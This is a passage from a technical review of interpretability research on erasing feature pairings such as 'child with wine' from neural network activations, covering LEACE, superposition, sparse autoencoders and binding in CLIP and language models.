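which is ¼ when the picture contains both parts or neither, and −¼ when it contains exactly one. This label has zero covariance with a and with b. Its covariance with ab is 1/16, so

Cov(x, t) = γ/16.

LEACE on t therefore removes only γ, the interaction component. If γ lies outside the span of α and β, each part keeps an R² of about 1, although separating nearly parallel directions amplifies noise. If γ lies inside the span, the edit damages the parts. For example, if γ points along α, the edit removes the child feature altogether.

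In an additive code γ = 0, so the activations linearly guard t before any edit, and LEACE changes nothing. The network can still represent a child with wine as the sum of the two parts, so a developer who measured only t could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network doesn't represent the combination.

After an edit removes a nonzero γ, a linear probe can still partly predict the label ab, because ½a + ½b − ¼ explains two thirds of its variance. Adding a threshold makes the prediction perfect, since the test a + b > 1.5 detects every instance of the pairing, as it does with the red and square neurons of the additive code.

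### How later layers rebuild the pairing

Neural networks contain such thresholds throughout. A common one is ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the four possible pictures, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same as ab. A single neuron in the next layer can therefore recompute the pairing from a and b and write it back into the activations.

Belrose and colleagues describe concept scrubbing, a procedure that would undo some of this. It fits LEACE to the first layer, feeds the edited activations into the second layer, fits LEACE there, and continues to the end of the network. With t as the label, each new edit would remove the interaction that the previous layer had rebuilt. They tested the procedure on parts of speech, a much broader concept. In the language model LLaMA 7B, it raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text,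 while erasing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. They write that the method still needs tests on much narrower concepts. A pairing of features would be such a concept.

Even if every layer passed the test, the network's final step could still reveal the pairing. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. In terms of the pictures, the horizontal axis shows whether there is a child and the vertical axis whether there is wine. Each quadrant has one label, which it shares with the opposite quadrant, so the label corresponds to t. No linear predictor of the label does better than chance. But a softmax classifier, which turns several linear scores into probabilities, can identify the quadrant, and therefore the label, using the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), scaled up.

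Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with only two outputs can't leak a guarded yes-or-no label in this way. The proof doesn't cover the final step of a language model, which is a softmax over thousands of possible words or word fragments.

Stronger erasers address part of the problem. Nonlinear predictors can often still recover a concept after linear erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) therefore looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, the same for every value of the label. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations so that the probe fails, while keeping them close to activations that natural inputs produce. It works best when LEACE is run first.

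But no eraser, linear or not, can hide a co-occurrence pairing while both parts stay readable in every input, because anyone who can read both parts can check whether both are present. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that its ideal eraser removes a concept and keeps everything else, assuming the concept and the rest are statistically independent. If they aren't, some of what should remain reveals the concept, so removing the concept conflicts with keeping the rest. A pairing always depends on its parts, so it can't meet this assumption.

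The conflict has a measurable minimum cost. According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), activations that contain no information at all about a label A can retain at most H(X | A) bits about the original activations X. This is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For the two coin flips, ignoring noise, X contains 2 bits. If ab = 1, nothing about the picture remains uncertain. If ab = 0, which happens three quarters of the time, there are three equally likely possibilities. The maximum is therefore

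¾ · log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits.

A simple edit reaches this limit. Whenever both parts are present, it replaces the activations with those of one of the other three cases, chosen at random. The edited activations are independent of ab, and each part can be read from them correctly in five out of six pictures. All the errors occur in pictures that contained both parts.

This argument doesn't apply to bound pairings, such as which color belongs to which shape, if a scene can contain several objects. An edit could in principle make a red square beside a blue circle indistinguishable from a blue square beside a red circle, while leaving all four features readable. If each picture contained only one object, red and square together would again imply a red square.

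Removing the information about which features go together might not stop a generator from producing a harmful combination. A model that kept "child", "adult", "wine" and "juice" but lost the information about who holds which glass could still, by chance, generate the child holding the wine.

### Associated labels in trained models

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the same conflict between single attributes of images. In its setting, a hospital shares activations of X-ray images so that others can diagnose a condition W, but wants to hide a sensitive attribute Z. A linear score that is useful for the diagnosis must have different averages for W = 1 and W = 0. The paper proves that when W and Z are associated and the activations linearly guard Z, any such score must also differ, on average, between inputs with the same W but different Z.

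The proof also works if W is "child" and Z is "child and wine", although Z can never be true when W is false. In the additive example, the child score that remains after the edit is a − b, which is 1 for a child alone and 0 for a child with wine. The edit suppressed the linear signal for the pairing by lowering the child score when wine is present.

He and colleagues found a similar effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. W was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and Z was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. When LEACE erased the presence of a tube from the activations of RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays,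 the AUROC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

Most of that loss came from ranking images with both a pneumothorax and a tube above images with neither, where the classifier's score fell from about 0.95 to about 0.61. For a pneumothorax without a tube, the score fell only from 0.886 to 0.808. The edit had moved images with both features towards those with neither, as in the worked example. A nonlinear classifier for pneumothorax lost much less, going from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information was still there but less accessible.

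LEACE did not hide the tube well either. When He and colleagues trained and tested a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE, it scored exactly 0.5, as the guarantee requires. But on new images, an attack that was given the diagnosis and could use a nonlinear network still distinguished images with a tube from those without one among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), removes the directions that covary with Z among inputs with the same W. It lets the overall association between Z and the activations remain, because anyone who learns the diagnosis can already guess from it whether there is a tube. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that in realistic settings with uncertain task labels, any representation useful for a task must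 leak information about other attributes. TC-LEACE restored the linear classifier for pneumothorax to 0.865, while the attack within each diagnosis did about as well as before, at 0.767.

The second experiment used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs. After LEACE, attacks with access to W still detected Z with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. Among the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss LEACE caused in comparisons between inputs that differ in both labels. Over all 85 pairs, most of which were weakly associated, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

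### Hiding one part only beside the other

He and colleagues did not test pairings, but their change of target suggests a useful edit for the worked example. Let W be "child" and Z be "child and wine". In pictures without a child, Z is always 0, so there is nothing to remove. In pictures with a child, Z depends only on whether there is wine, and its covariance with x is (β + γ)/4. TC-LEACE would therefore remove β + γ, the change that wine makes when a child is present.

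Suppose γ lies outside the span of α and β, and choose the linear edit that removes β + γ but leaves α and β unchanged. A picture with both parts then has the signal

α + (β + γ) → α + 0 = α,

which is the signal of a child alone. A picture with wine and no child keeps its signal, β. The table compares this edit with the earlier ones, giving the activations relative to a picture with neither part and ignoring noise. The last two rows assume that the edit leaves α and β unchanged.

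| Direction removed | Child only | Wine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| α + β, in an additive code | ½(α − β) | ½(β − α) | 0 |
| γ | α | β | α + β |
| β + γ | α | β | α |

Removing γ preserves both features in every input, so a later neuron can rebuild the pairing. Removing β + γ prevents this, even in a nonlinear network, because nothing in the edited activations distinguishes a child with wine from a child without it. However, the model then can't detect wine when a child is in the picture. It can still detect wine when there is an adult and no child, as an operator who wants to keep overlapping pairs, such as an adult with wine, would need.

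The edit would have to cover every route by which information about the wine could reach the output, such as other layers or the activations for other words in the prompt. It also applies to every child near wine, including a child with juice at a family dinner. And it depends entirely on the interaction component, because in an additive code β + γ is just β, and removing that would delete wine from every picture.

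## Pairings when features share the same neurons

In the worked examples so far, "child", "wine" and their interaction component each had a separate direction. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Large models probably represent far more features than that by storing them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Editing one feature can therefore disturb others, and a layer can compute a pairing without a neuron dedicated to it.

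### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. A feature was absent with a set probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. In one test, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When all five were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it could keep more, and the directions of five equally important features pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

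The drawback is interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any feature whose direction overlaps with it. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour and −0.81 to each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative totals, and a negative bias b reduces the small positive ones. This works well only if few features are present at once. Without the ReLU, interference outweighs the benefit of the extra features, and the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

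In the most extreme arrangement, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Let a = 1 if there is a child, b = 1 if there is wine, and h = a − b. Then ReLU(h) detects a child alone and ReLU(−h) detects wine alone. If both are present, h = 0 and both readouts are 0. LEACE also left the signal a − b after it erased the pairing from an additive code. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variance of two such features as they become rarer, while a linear readout never recovers more than half.

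The toy networks mostly avoided this arrangement for features that often occurred together. They gave such features orthogonal directions if there was room, and similar ones otherwise. If two features always appeared together and only one dimension was free, the network stored their sum, which represents the pairing but not the individual features. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions.

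*Hidden not Deleted* measured this tendency in 1,200 small networks. When two features occurred independently, 13 of 240 networks (5.4%) gave them nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.9. When the training data never contained both at once, 116 of 240 (48.3%) did. Preventing the overlap also made each feature slightly rarer, so co-occurrence was not the only difference. Still, filtering pictures of children with wine out of the training data may push the two features towards opposite directions, which would make them harder to edit separately. The effect is probably weaker in a large model, which has thousands of dimensions.

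### The cost of removing one direction

If an operator removes one feature of the pentagon by deleting its direction from the activations, its two neighbours keep 95% of their length and the other two features keep 59%. But all four now lie on a single line, so some become indistinguishable. For example, one neighbour at 62% strength produces the same activations as the feature next to it at full strength.

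No linear edit can remove one of these directions without damaging others. The four remaining directions span the plane, so an edit that left them all unchanged would leave the whole plane unchanged, including the direction it was supposed to remove. The same is true of a pairing's interaction component if the other features in the layer span the whole activation space, as they usually do in heavy superposition. A linear edit can then protect a few chosen features, such as "child" and "wine", but only by damaging others.

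Protecting even one feature is costly if its direction is close to the one being removed. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 for the feature to keep and the feature to remove, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. *Hidden not Deleted* proves that if a matrix P satisfies Pu = u and Pv = 0, it must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

(1 − ρ²)^(−1/2).

To see why, write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)·s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. The edit deletes the first term, so it must rebuild all of u from the second by turning s into u/√(1 − ρ²).

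For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.15, which is small. For ρ = 0.95 it is 3.20, so the variance of any noise along s increases about tenfold. The edit also amplifies other features that overlap with s. An edit that stretches nothing must instead change u by at least 13% of its length for ρ = 0.5 and 69% for ρ = 0.95.

The bound also applies to pairings. If v is the direction of the interaction component γ, and u is the direction closest to v in the plane spanned by the two parts, the formula gives the minimum penalty for removing γ while keeping both parts.

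If ρ is 1 or −1, no linear edit can keep one feature and remove the other. The researchers tested ρ = −1 in networks that compressed 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature was present in 10% of inputs, and they fixed two of them, A and B, in opposite directions. In 30 such networks, deleting B's direction reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.499, or chance, and raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. Always predicting that A is absent would give an error of about 0.041, so the edit made the output for A slightly less accurate than that constant prediction. LEACE raised A's error to 0.044.

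### A silent output can hide a feature

The alternative is to leave the shared direction alone and suppress B only at the output. The researchers froze the compression step and trained the rest of the network with a penalty for outputting B. The AUROC for B fell to 0.504, while A's error did not change because each output had its own weights.

However, the network still represented B. Before the final ReLU, the score for B still rose when B was present, but training had made its bias so negative that the total rarely exceeded zero. Restoring the old bias, a single number, raised the AUROC to 0.820. In a larger group of 100 networks, the restored output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B, with false alarms on about 1% of the others.

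A feature can also appear to recover when it has not. When the researchers replaced the final ReLU with an absolute value, the output for B became large again, so an auditor who looked only at inputs containing B would have concluded that the feature was back. But in all 100 networks, that output responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, and its AUROC over all inputs was 0.159, far worse than chance.

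The hidden signal was much weaker when training could also change the compression step. B's vector then shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias had no effect. A linear probe scored 0.511, close to chance, but a nonlinear probe scored 0.722. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced the nonlinear probe's score to chance too.

Interference caused most of this shrinkage. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B, and B's vector shrank to 0.0025 because it had been disturbing the other predictions. When they kept B out of the training inputs, its vector stayed at exactly 0.2. This suggests that fine-tuning on data that excludes the target may leave its representation in place. But the explanation assumes that B is independent of the features to be kept. A pairing is never independent of its parts, so training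 the network to report the parts could help preserve the pairing.

### Computing every pairing with few neurons

Neural networks can use superposition to compute as well as to store features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how many neurons one layer needs to make every pairing of m features linearly readable, a task they call universal AND. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairings, and the obvious design uses one neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), for each pairing of features a and b.

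Their design uses far fewer neurons by assuming that only a few features are present at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are present. The pairing of child and wine is read from the average activation of all neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to any given feature with a probability of 10%. About 100 neurons connect to both "child" and "wine". Their average activation is roughly:

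- 1 for a child with wine
- 0.1 for a child with a bicycle, since only the neurons that also connect to "bicycle" fire
- 0.01 for a dog with a bicycle
- 1.1 for a child with wine and a bicycle

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer each time, and the layer has about one neuron for every 50 pairings.

In larger layers, Hänni and colleagues make the connections sparser and prove that the readout error stays below a chosen ε. The number of neurons needed grows as log⁸m/ε² if each feature has its own input, and as √m/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, if the input features are themselves in superposition. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for superposed inputs, but that exponent matches its result for many-layer circuits, which need extra steps to correct errors. Its single-layer theorem gives √m, as does the survey by Shi and colleagues.

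These bounds assume that features are either on or off, that the maximum number present stays fixed as m grows, and that whoever builds the readouts knows the weights. They are also uninformative for networks of realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. Requiring an error below 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to about 2.5 trillion, which exceeds the 500 billion neurons of the obvious design.

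### Deleting neurons that serve many pairings

In the example with 10,000 neurons, each neuron connects to about 100 features and so helps to compute about 4,950 pairings. Deleting the 100 neurons that "child" and "wine" share removes that pairing's readout entirely. The readout for a child with lemonade also depends on about 100 neurons, and about ten of them connect to "wine", so its value falls from 1 to about 0.9. A pairing that includes neither "child" nor "wine" loses about 1%.

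Each deletion does little damage to overlapping pairs, but the damage accumulates. If an operator removed the pairings of "child" with ten different alcoholic drinks in the same way, the readout for a child with lemonade would fall to about 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, below the threshold. A later layer with access to both parts of a deleted pairing could also rebuild it.

Trained networks may share neurons even more widely. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND, typically with 1,000 neurons and 100 features, three of them present at a time. Each neuron connected to every feature rather than to a small subset. It gave each feature one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest.

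For any one pairing, this divides the neurons into four groups. Neurons in N₁ have a weight of 0.1 for both child and wine, and those in N₄ have −0.25 for both. N₂ has 0.1 for child and −0.25 for wine, and N₃ has the reverse. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other features, their activations are:

| Child | Wine | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | N₄ | 4(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ + N₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
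| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every neuron contributes to the pairing in the last column and to all 4,949 others, so deleting neurons cannot remove the pairing of a child with wine without affecting other pairings. Newgas found this design even in layers large enough to give each pairing its own neuron. By his approximate calculation, it is more accurate than the sparse design when few features are present, because each readout averages over more neurons. When ten or more features were present, some networks stopped computing pairings and output roughly 0.4(a + b), a weighted sum of the two features.

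Each pairing had its own output in Newgas's networks, so an operator could still silence one pairing's output without affecting the others. But this would only suppress the pairing, which would remain readable from the neurons. In a larger model, later layers would also read many pairings through the same weights.

Some toy networks learn a less dense code. Shi and colleagues describe networks with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the networks handled half the features and ignored the rest. When trained with a loss that penalized large errors more heavily, they handled all 100, and each feature used only five to seven neurons. The damage from a deletion may therefore depend on training details unrelated to the pairing.

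### Readable but unused

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairing of sparse features linearly readable. Newgas saw something similar when he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. A probe that detects "child with wine" may therefore be reading a by-product that the rest of the network never uses.

This makes probes a harsh test of removal. If a network keeps both features, a later wide layer could make their pairing readable again without having learned anything about it. Testing whether the network uses the pairing requires changing how the pairing is represented and checking whether the output changes.

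### What sparse autoencoders find

Because features in superposition don't line up with neurons, researchers often look for their directions with sparse autoencoders, a common form of dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder has many units, called latents, each with its own direction. It approximates a network's activations as a weighted sum of these directions, and training penalises both the approximation error and the total strength of the active latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, but on average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

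The penalty can favour a single latent for a pairing over separate latents for its parts. Suppose the network has an additive code in which "child" and "wine" are orthogonal vectors of length 1. With one latent for each, an input containing both has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reproduce the same activations with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate ones for "red" and "triangle". A latent for a pairing is therefore not evidence that the network has an interaction component.

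Failing to find a feature for a pairing isn't evidence that the network lacks one, since dictionary learning can miss rare pairings, as Wattenberg and Viégas warned. An autoencoder may represent a child with wine using only its features for the child and the wine, leaving the interaction component in the approximation error. The three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the rest could include rare pairings.

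Trained autoencoders seem to contain many composed latents. Shi and colleagues report that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second, smaller autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of one built for GPT-2. The smaller autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own latents for each. The paper interprets the original latents as combinations of simpler concepts. The analysis looked only at the directions and did not test whether GPT-2 itself processes the combinations as units.

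Autoencoders can also split a feature into several latents. Shi and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with only two features, in which 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better in training than the best set of two. In GPT-2 small, an autoencoder spread a yes-or-no property of a sentence across at least ten latents. A pairing might similarly be split into separate latents for a child with wine at a wedding, in a restaurant and in a cartoon.

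A related problem, absorption, affects the individual features in a combination. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter instead, and removing that latent made the model much worse at identifying the letter. If a latent for "child with wine" absorbed "child" in this way, the ordinary child latent would not activate on inputs that combine a child with wine, which are the ones an operator cares about.

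### Editing a single latent

The effect of switching off a latent therefore depends on how the autoencoder happened to divide the activations. If it has separate latents for "child" and "wine", switching off the "wine" latent removes wine everywhere, including from pictures of adults. The operator can instead switch off "wine" only when "child" is also active. This rule has the same effect as the linear edit that hid wine beside a child. Because the rule isn't linear, it works even in an additive code.

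If one latent represents the whole pairing, switching it off removes the child as well as the wine, just as silencing a neuron does in a conjunctive code. Replacing the latent's direction with the direction for "child" would avoid this. Editing such a latent can be convenient even if the network has no corresponding unit, provided the latent is active for every version of the pairing. Splitting makes it unlikely that one latent covers every version, so the operator would have to search for the others too.

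Later layers can also create an effect that neither latent has alone. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes measuring this by removing different subsets of latents, holding the rest of the activations fixed, and recording how the output changes. For a pairing, one would remove "child" alone, "wine" alone, and then both together. If the effect of removing both differs from the sum of the separate effects, the later layers are combining the two features. Testing the latents one at a time would miss that interaction, even if the autoencoder had recovered both features perfectly.

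## How trained models represent pairings

In the most closely studied image models, much of a pairing's vector comes from its individual parts, but some comes from the interaction between them. Language models rely more on tags, which mark the words that belong together regardless of their meaning. Almost all of this evidence comes from harmless pairings, such as colors with shapes or people with countries, so conclusions about harmful pairings are mostly inference.

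### Adding and subtracting objects

CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a single vector. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied these vectors for scenes with two objects, such as colored shapes or colored animals. To estimate the vector for a red cube, they averaged the vectors of all scenes that contained one. They then added the vectors of two objects and compared the sum with CLIP's vector for the scene containing both.

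The totals explained 75–84% of the variance between pictures and 90–92% of the variance between captions. An untrained text encoder of the same design reached 47–69%, so part of this fit does not come from training.

If scenes are roughly sums of objects, simple arithmetic can change what they contain. For a scene with vector z, the researchers replaced one object by calculating

z′ = z − u(red cube) + u(blue cube),

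where u is the average vector for an object. They then looked for the real scene whose vector was closest to z′. For pictures of three-dimensional shapes, it was the intended scene almost every time. Object vectors taken from pictures of one object on its own worked in 97% of cases. The researchers also tried 625 more natural images, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. The closest scene was the right one 68% of the time, compared with 0.16% by chance.

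An operator might use the same arithmetic to change "child with wine" to "child with juice", although the experiments did not test harmful pairings. The operator would first need a probe that detects the pairing, and would then edit only the scenes that contain it, because subtracting the same vector from every scene shifts them all equally and removes nothing.

The arithmetic was much less reliable when the two objects shared a feature, as with a red cube beside a red sphere. In these cases, the closest scene was the intended one for only 38% of the pictures of three-dimensional shapes, 14% of the pictures of flat shapes and 73% of the captions. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the overlapping features interfere. The vector for a picture with two red objects may also contain less than twice as much "red" as the vector for a picture with one, so subtracting a full red-cube vector would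 remove some of the sphere's redness too. This would fit their finding that weaker edits often worked better in these cases. The lower reliability matters for removal because a harmful pairing may well appear next to a pair that shares a feature with it, as when a child and an adult both have wine.

### What remains without the parts

Uselis and colleagues also subtracted average vectors for single features, such as "red" and "cube", and trained new linear probes on what was left. A probe got a scene right only if it ranked every feature or object in the scene above every absent one. The table gives the share of scenes that the probes got right.

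| Vectors subtracted | Features, captions | Objects, captions | Features, pictures | Objects, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Features | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Objects | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

After the features were subtracted, probes could still identify most of the objects. The probes were using the interaction component, so CLIP's code is not purely additive. The colors and shapes were also still present in a nonlinear form, since identifying an object as a red cube also identifies its color and shape. Linear probes for color failed because subtracting the average for "red" gives red objects roughly the same mean as all the others. They fail after LEACE for the same reason.

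Subtracting the object vectors removed the objects along with their features, as silencing a neuron does in a conjunctive code. To keep the parts, an operator would instead subtract only the interaction component,

γ(red cube) = u(red cube) − u(red) − u(cube),

with every vector measured from the overall mean. Uselis and colleagues did not test this edit, and it might not be enough. In a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, all four features would remain, and so would the interaction component for "blue sphere". A later layer could then work out by elimination that the cube is red. In the same way, a model that still represented the adult as the one with the juice could work out that the child has the wine.

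Probes can read an interaction component in an untrained network, so finding one in a trained network doesn't show that training produced it. In an untrained image encoder, probes identified the objects in 71% of scenes, and in 66% after the researchers subtracted the features. This fits the proof by Hänni and colleagues that a wide enough layer with random weights makes pairings readable.

### Predicting a pairing's vector from its parts

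An operator can subtract an interaction component only after measuring it. The direct way is to average over examples of the harmful pairing, but these may be scarce or illegal to collect. Calculating the component from the individual features would be more convenient.

Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its features, but the networks could not reliably predict vectors for scenes made up of objects left out of the training data. The best predictions for these scenes had the right features in 97% of pictures but the right objects in only 17%. For captions, the figures were 100% and 21%. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. Knowing how CLIP combines "red" with "cube" therefore seems to help little in predicting how it combines "red" with "sphere", although another kind of predictor might find a rule that these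 missed. Each harmful pairing would probably need its own measurements.

The researchers then trained pairs of small transformers from scratch on artificial scenes. Given enough different combinations in training, these models also identified objects that they had never seen, and a short formula described their vectors well. For each object, it adds the two feature vectors and a product:

u(red) + u(cube) + v(red) ⊙ v(cube).

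Here v is a second vector for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, as some vector symbolic architectures do. The product serves as the interaction component. Researchers can estimate each feature's v from harmless pairings, then calculate the product for a pairing the model has never been given.

A version that multiplied the features of both objects together fitted even better. That would complicate an edit, because the product for a red cube beside a blue sphere differs from the product for a red cube beside a green cylinder, so there is no fixed red-cube term to subtract. This version did not work for CLIP or DINOv2 either, and recovered their features but almost none of their objects.

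### Binding that CLIP scores miss

CLIP's vectors contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but comparisons between pictures and captions barely use it. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on pictures of two objects. Each picture came with a correct caption and a caption that swapped the objects' colors or other attributes. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 50–56% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. Yet linear probes on the picture vectors alone identified the attribute of a given object in 95–99% of cases, including for combinations missing from the probes' training data. Probes on the caption vectors reached 99–100%.

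A harder test resembled the search task that Treisman and Gelade gave people. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's picture vectors could tell whether the red sphere was present more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the vectors with captions did no better than chance.

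A CLIP score is therefore a poor test of whether an edit has removed a bound pairing. A child with juice beside an adult with wine would probably score about the same as a child with wine beside an adult with juice. The CLIP score is still a reasonable check for co-occurrence pairings, which is how Nie and colleagues use it.

The unused information is easy to recover. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix that multiplies the caption vectors, and left CLIP unchanged. With the matrix, the correct caption scored highest for 95% of test pictures of colored shapes, up from 58% without it. A developer who relied on CLIP scores might therefore conclude that a model had lost a pairing, when anyone with access to its vectors could recover the pairing with a matrix of about 590,000 numbers.

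Some binding information appears even when the training task doesn't require it. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Linear probes still matched attributes to objects with 66% accuracy for pictures and 85% for captions. Guessing between the two attributes present would be right half the time, so the picture vectors contained only a little binding information and the caption vectors a good deal.

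### Crowded pictures

A single vector is much less informative about small objects in crowded scenes. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) trained probes on the output of SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to identify a small target, such as a red circle or a purple triangle, among 10 to 50 other objects. To test whether a probe was only counting colors and shapes, the paper added second versions of the pictures in which the target swapped its color or shape with another object. The swap didn't change the totals for each color and shape, and a probe had to be right about both versions.

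Probes on a single vector for the whole picture did this correctly in 3.2–3.5% of cases, compared with 2.8% for guessing. A probe that learned which of the picture's 729 patches to weight most heavily was correct in 93.5%. Averaging explains much of the difference. If the exchange changes four patches near the target, the average over all 729 moves only about 0.5% as far as those patches do, and irrelevant differences elsewhere in the picture also move it.

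These results make CLIP's success in the search task less impressive. The pictures in that task contained only two kinds of distractor, and adding a red sphere slightly increases both the amount of red and the number of spheres. A classifier could have used those totals. Huang and colleagues' results for DINOv2's summary vector support the same interpretation.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues saw a smaller difference in photographs. They asked for the colors of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal. Probes on a single vector answered both questions correctly for about 4% of pairs, compared with 17% for a probe that used the question to choose patches. When the researchers supplied the location of each object, the figure was 33%. They attribute this low upper bound largely to noisy labels and multicolored objects.

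Vision-language models, language models that also take pictures as input, usually use the patch vectors directly, so an edit for such a model would have to act on those vectors rather than on the single vector.

### Overlapping codes in a vision-language model

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined how the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL represents colored letters. They showed the model all 16 combinations of four colors and four letters, each at 81 positions, averaged the vectors of the patches that contained the letter, and compared every combination with every other. In an additive code, a green T is moderately similar to a green L and to a red T, whereas in a conjunctive code it is no more similar to those than to a red L.

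The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the additive pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one. In an ideal additive code, two letters that share one feature are half as similar as two identical letters. This ideal pattern has a calculated correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, so the lower figure is not a sign of a partly conjunctive code. But a correlation of 0.93 leaves room for small interaction components.

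The overlap affects the model's attention. When Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target such as a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared the target's color or shape. As with "child" and "wine" in the additive code, an edit that deleted the direction "green + T" would also weaken "green" in a green L, a pair that an operator would want to keep.

Examining objects one at a time reduces this interference. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to write the coordinates, color and shape of each object before answering. The model then attended more to the target and much less to the distractors. In Molmo, which its developers had already trained to point at objects, attention moved from one object to the next. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another changed the coordinates Molmo produced, so attention was controlling the search.

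A system of this kind might suit conditional removal, because an operator could check each object for both features when the model reached it. This would avoid pairing one object's color with another's shape. The experiments did not test this use. For a pairing such as a child drinking wine, the model would also need to represent who is drinking.

### Binding identifiers in language models

A language model has to keep track of pairings that first appear in the text it is given. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short passages. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30B, an open-weight language model.

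They propose that the model attaches a binding identifier to each word, and that words that belong together have matching identifiers. An identifier is a tag in the form of a vector, which the model adds to the vector for the word's content:

- Alice: f(Alice) + b₁
- France: g(France) + c₁
- Bob: f(Bob) + b₂
- Thailand: g(Thailand) + c₂

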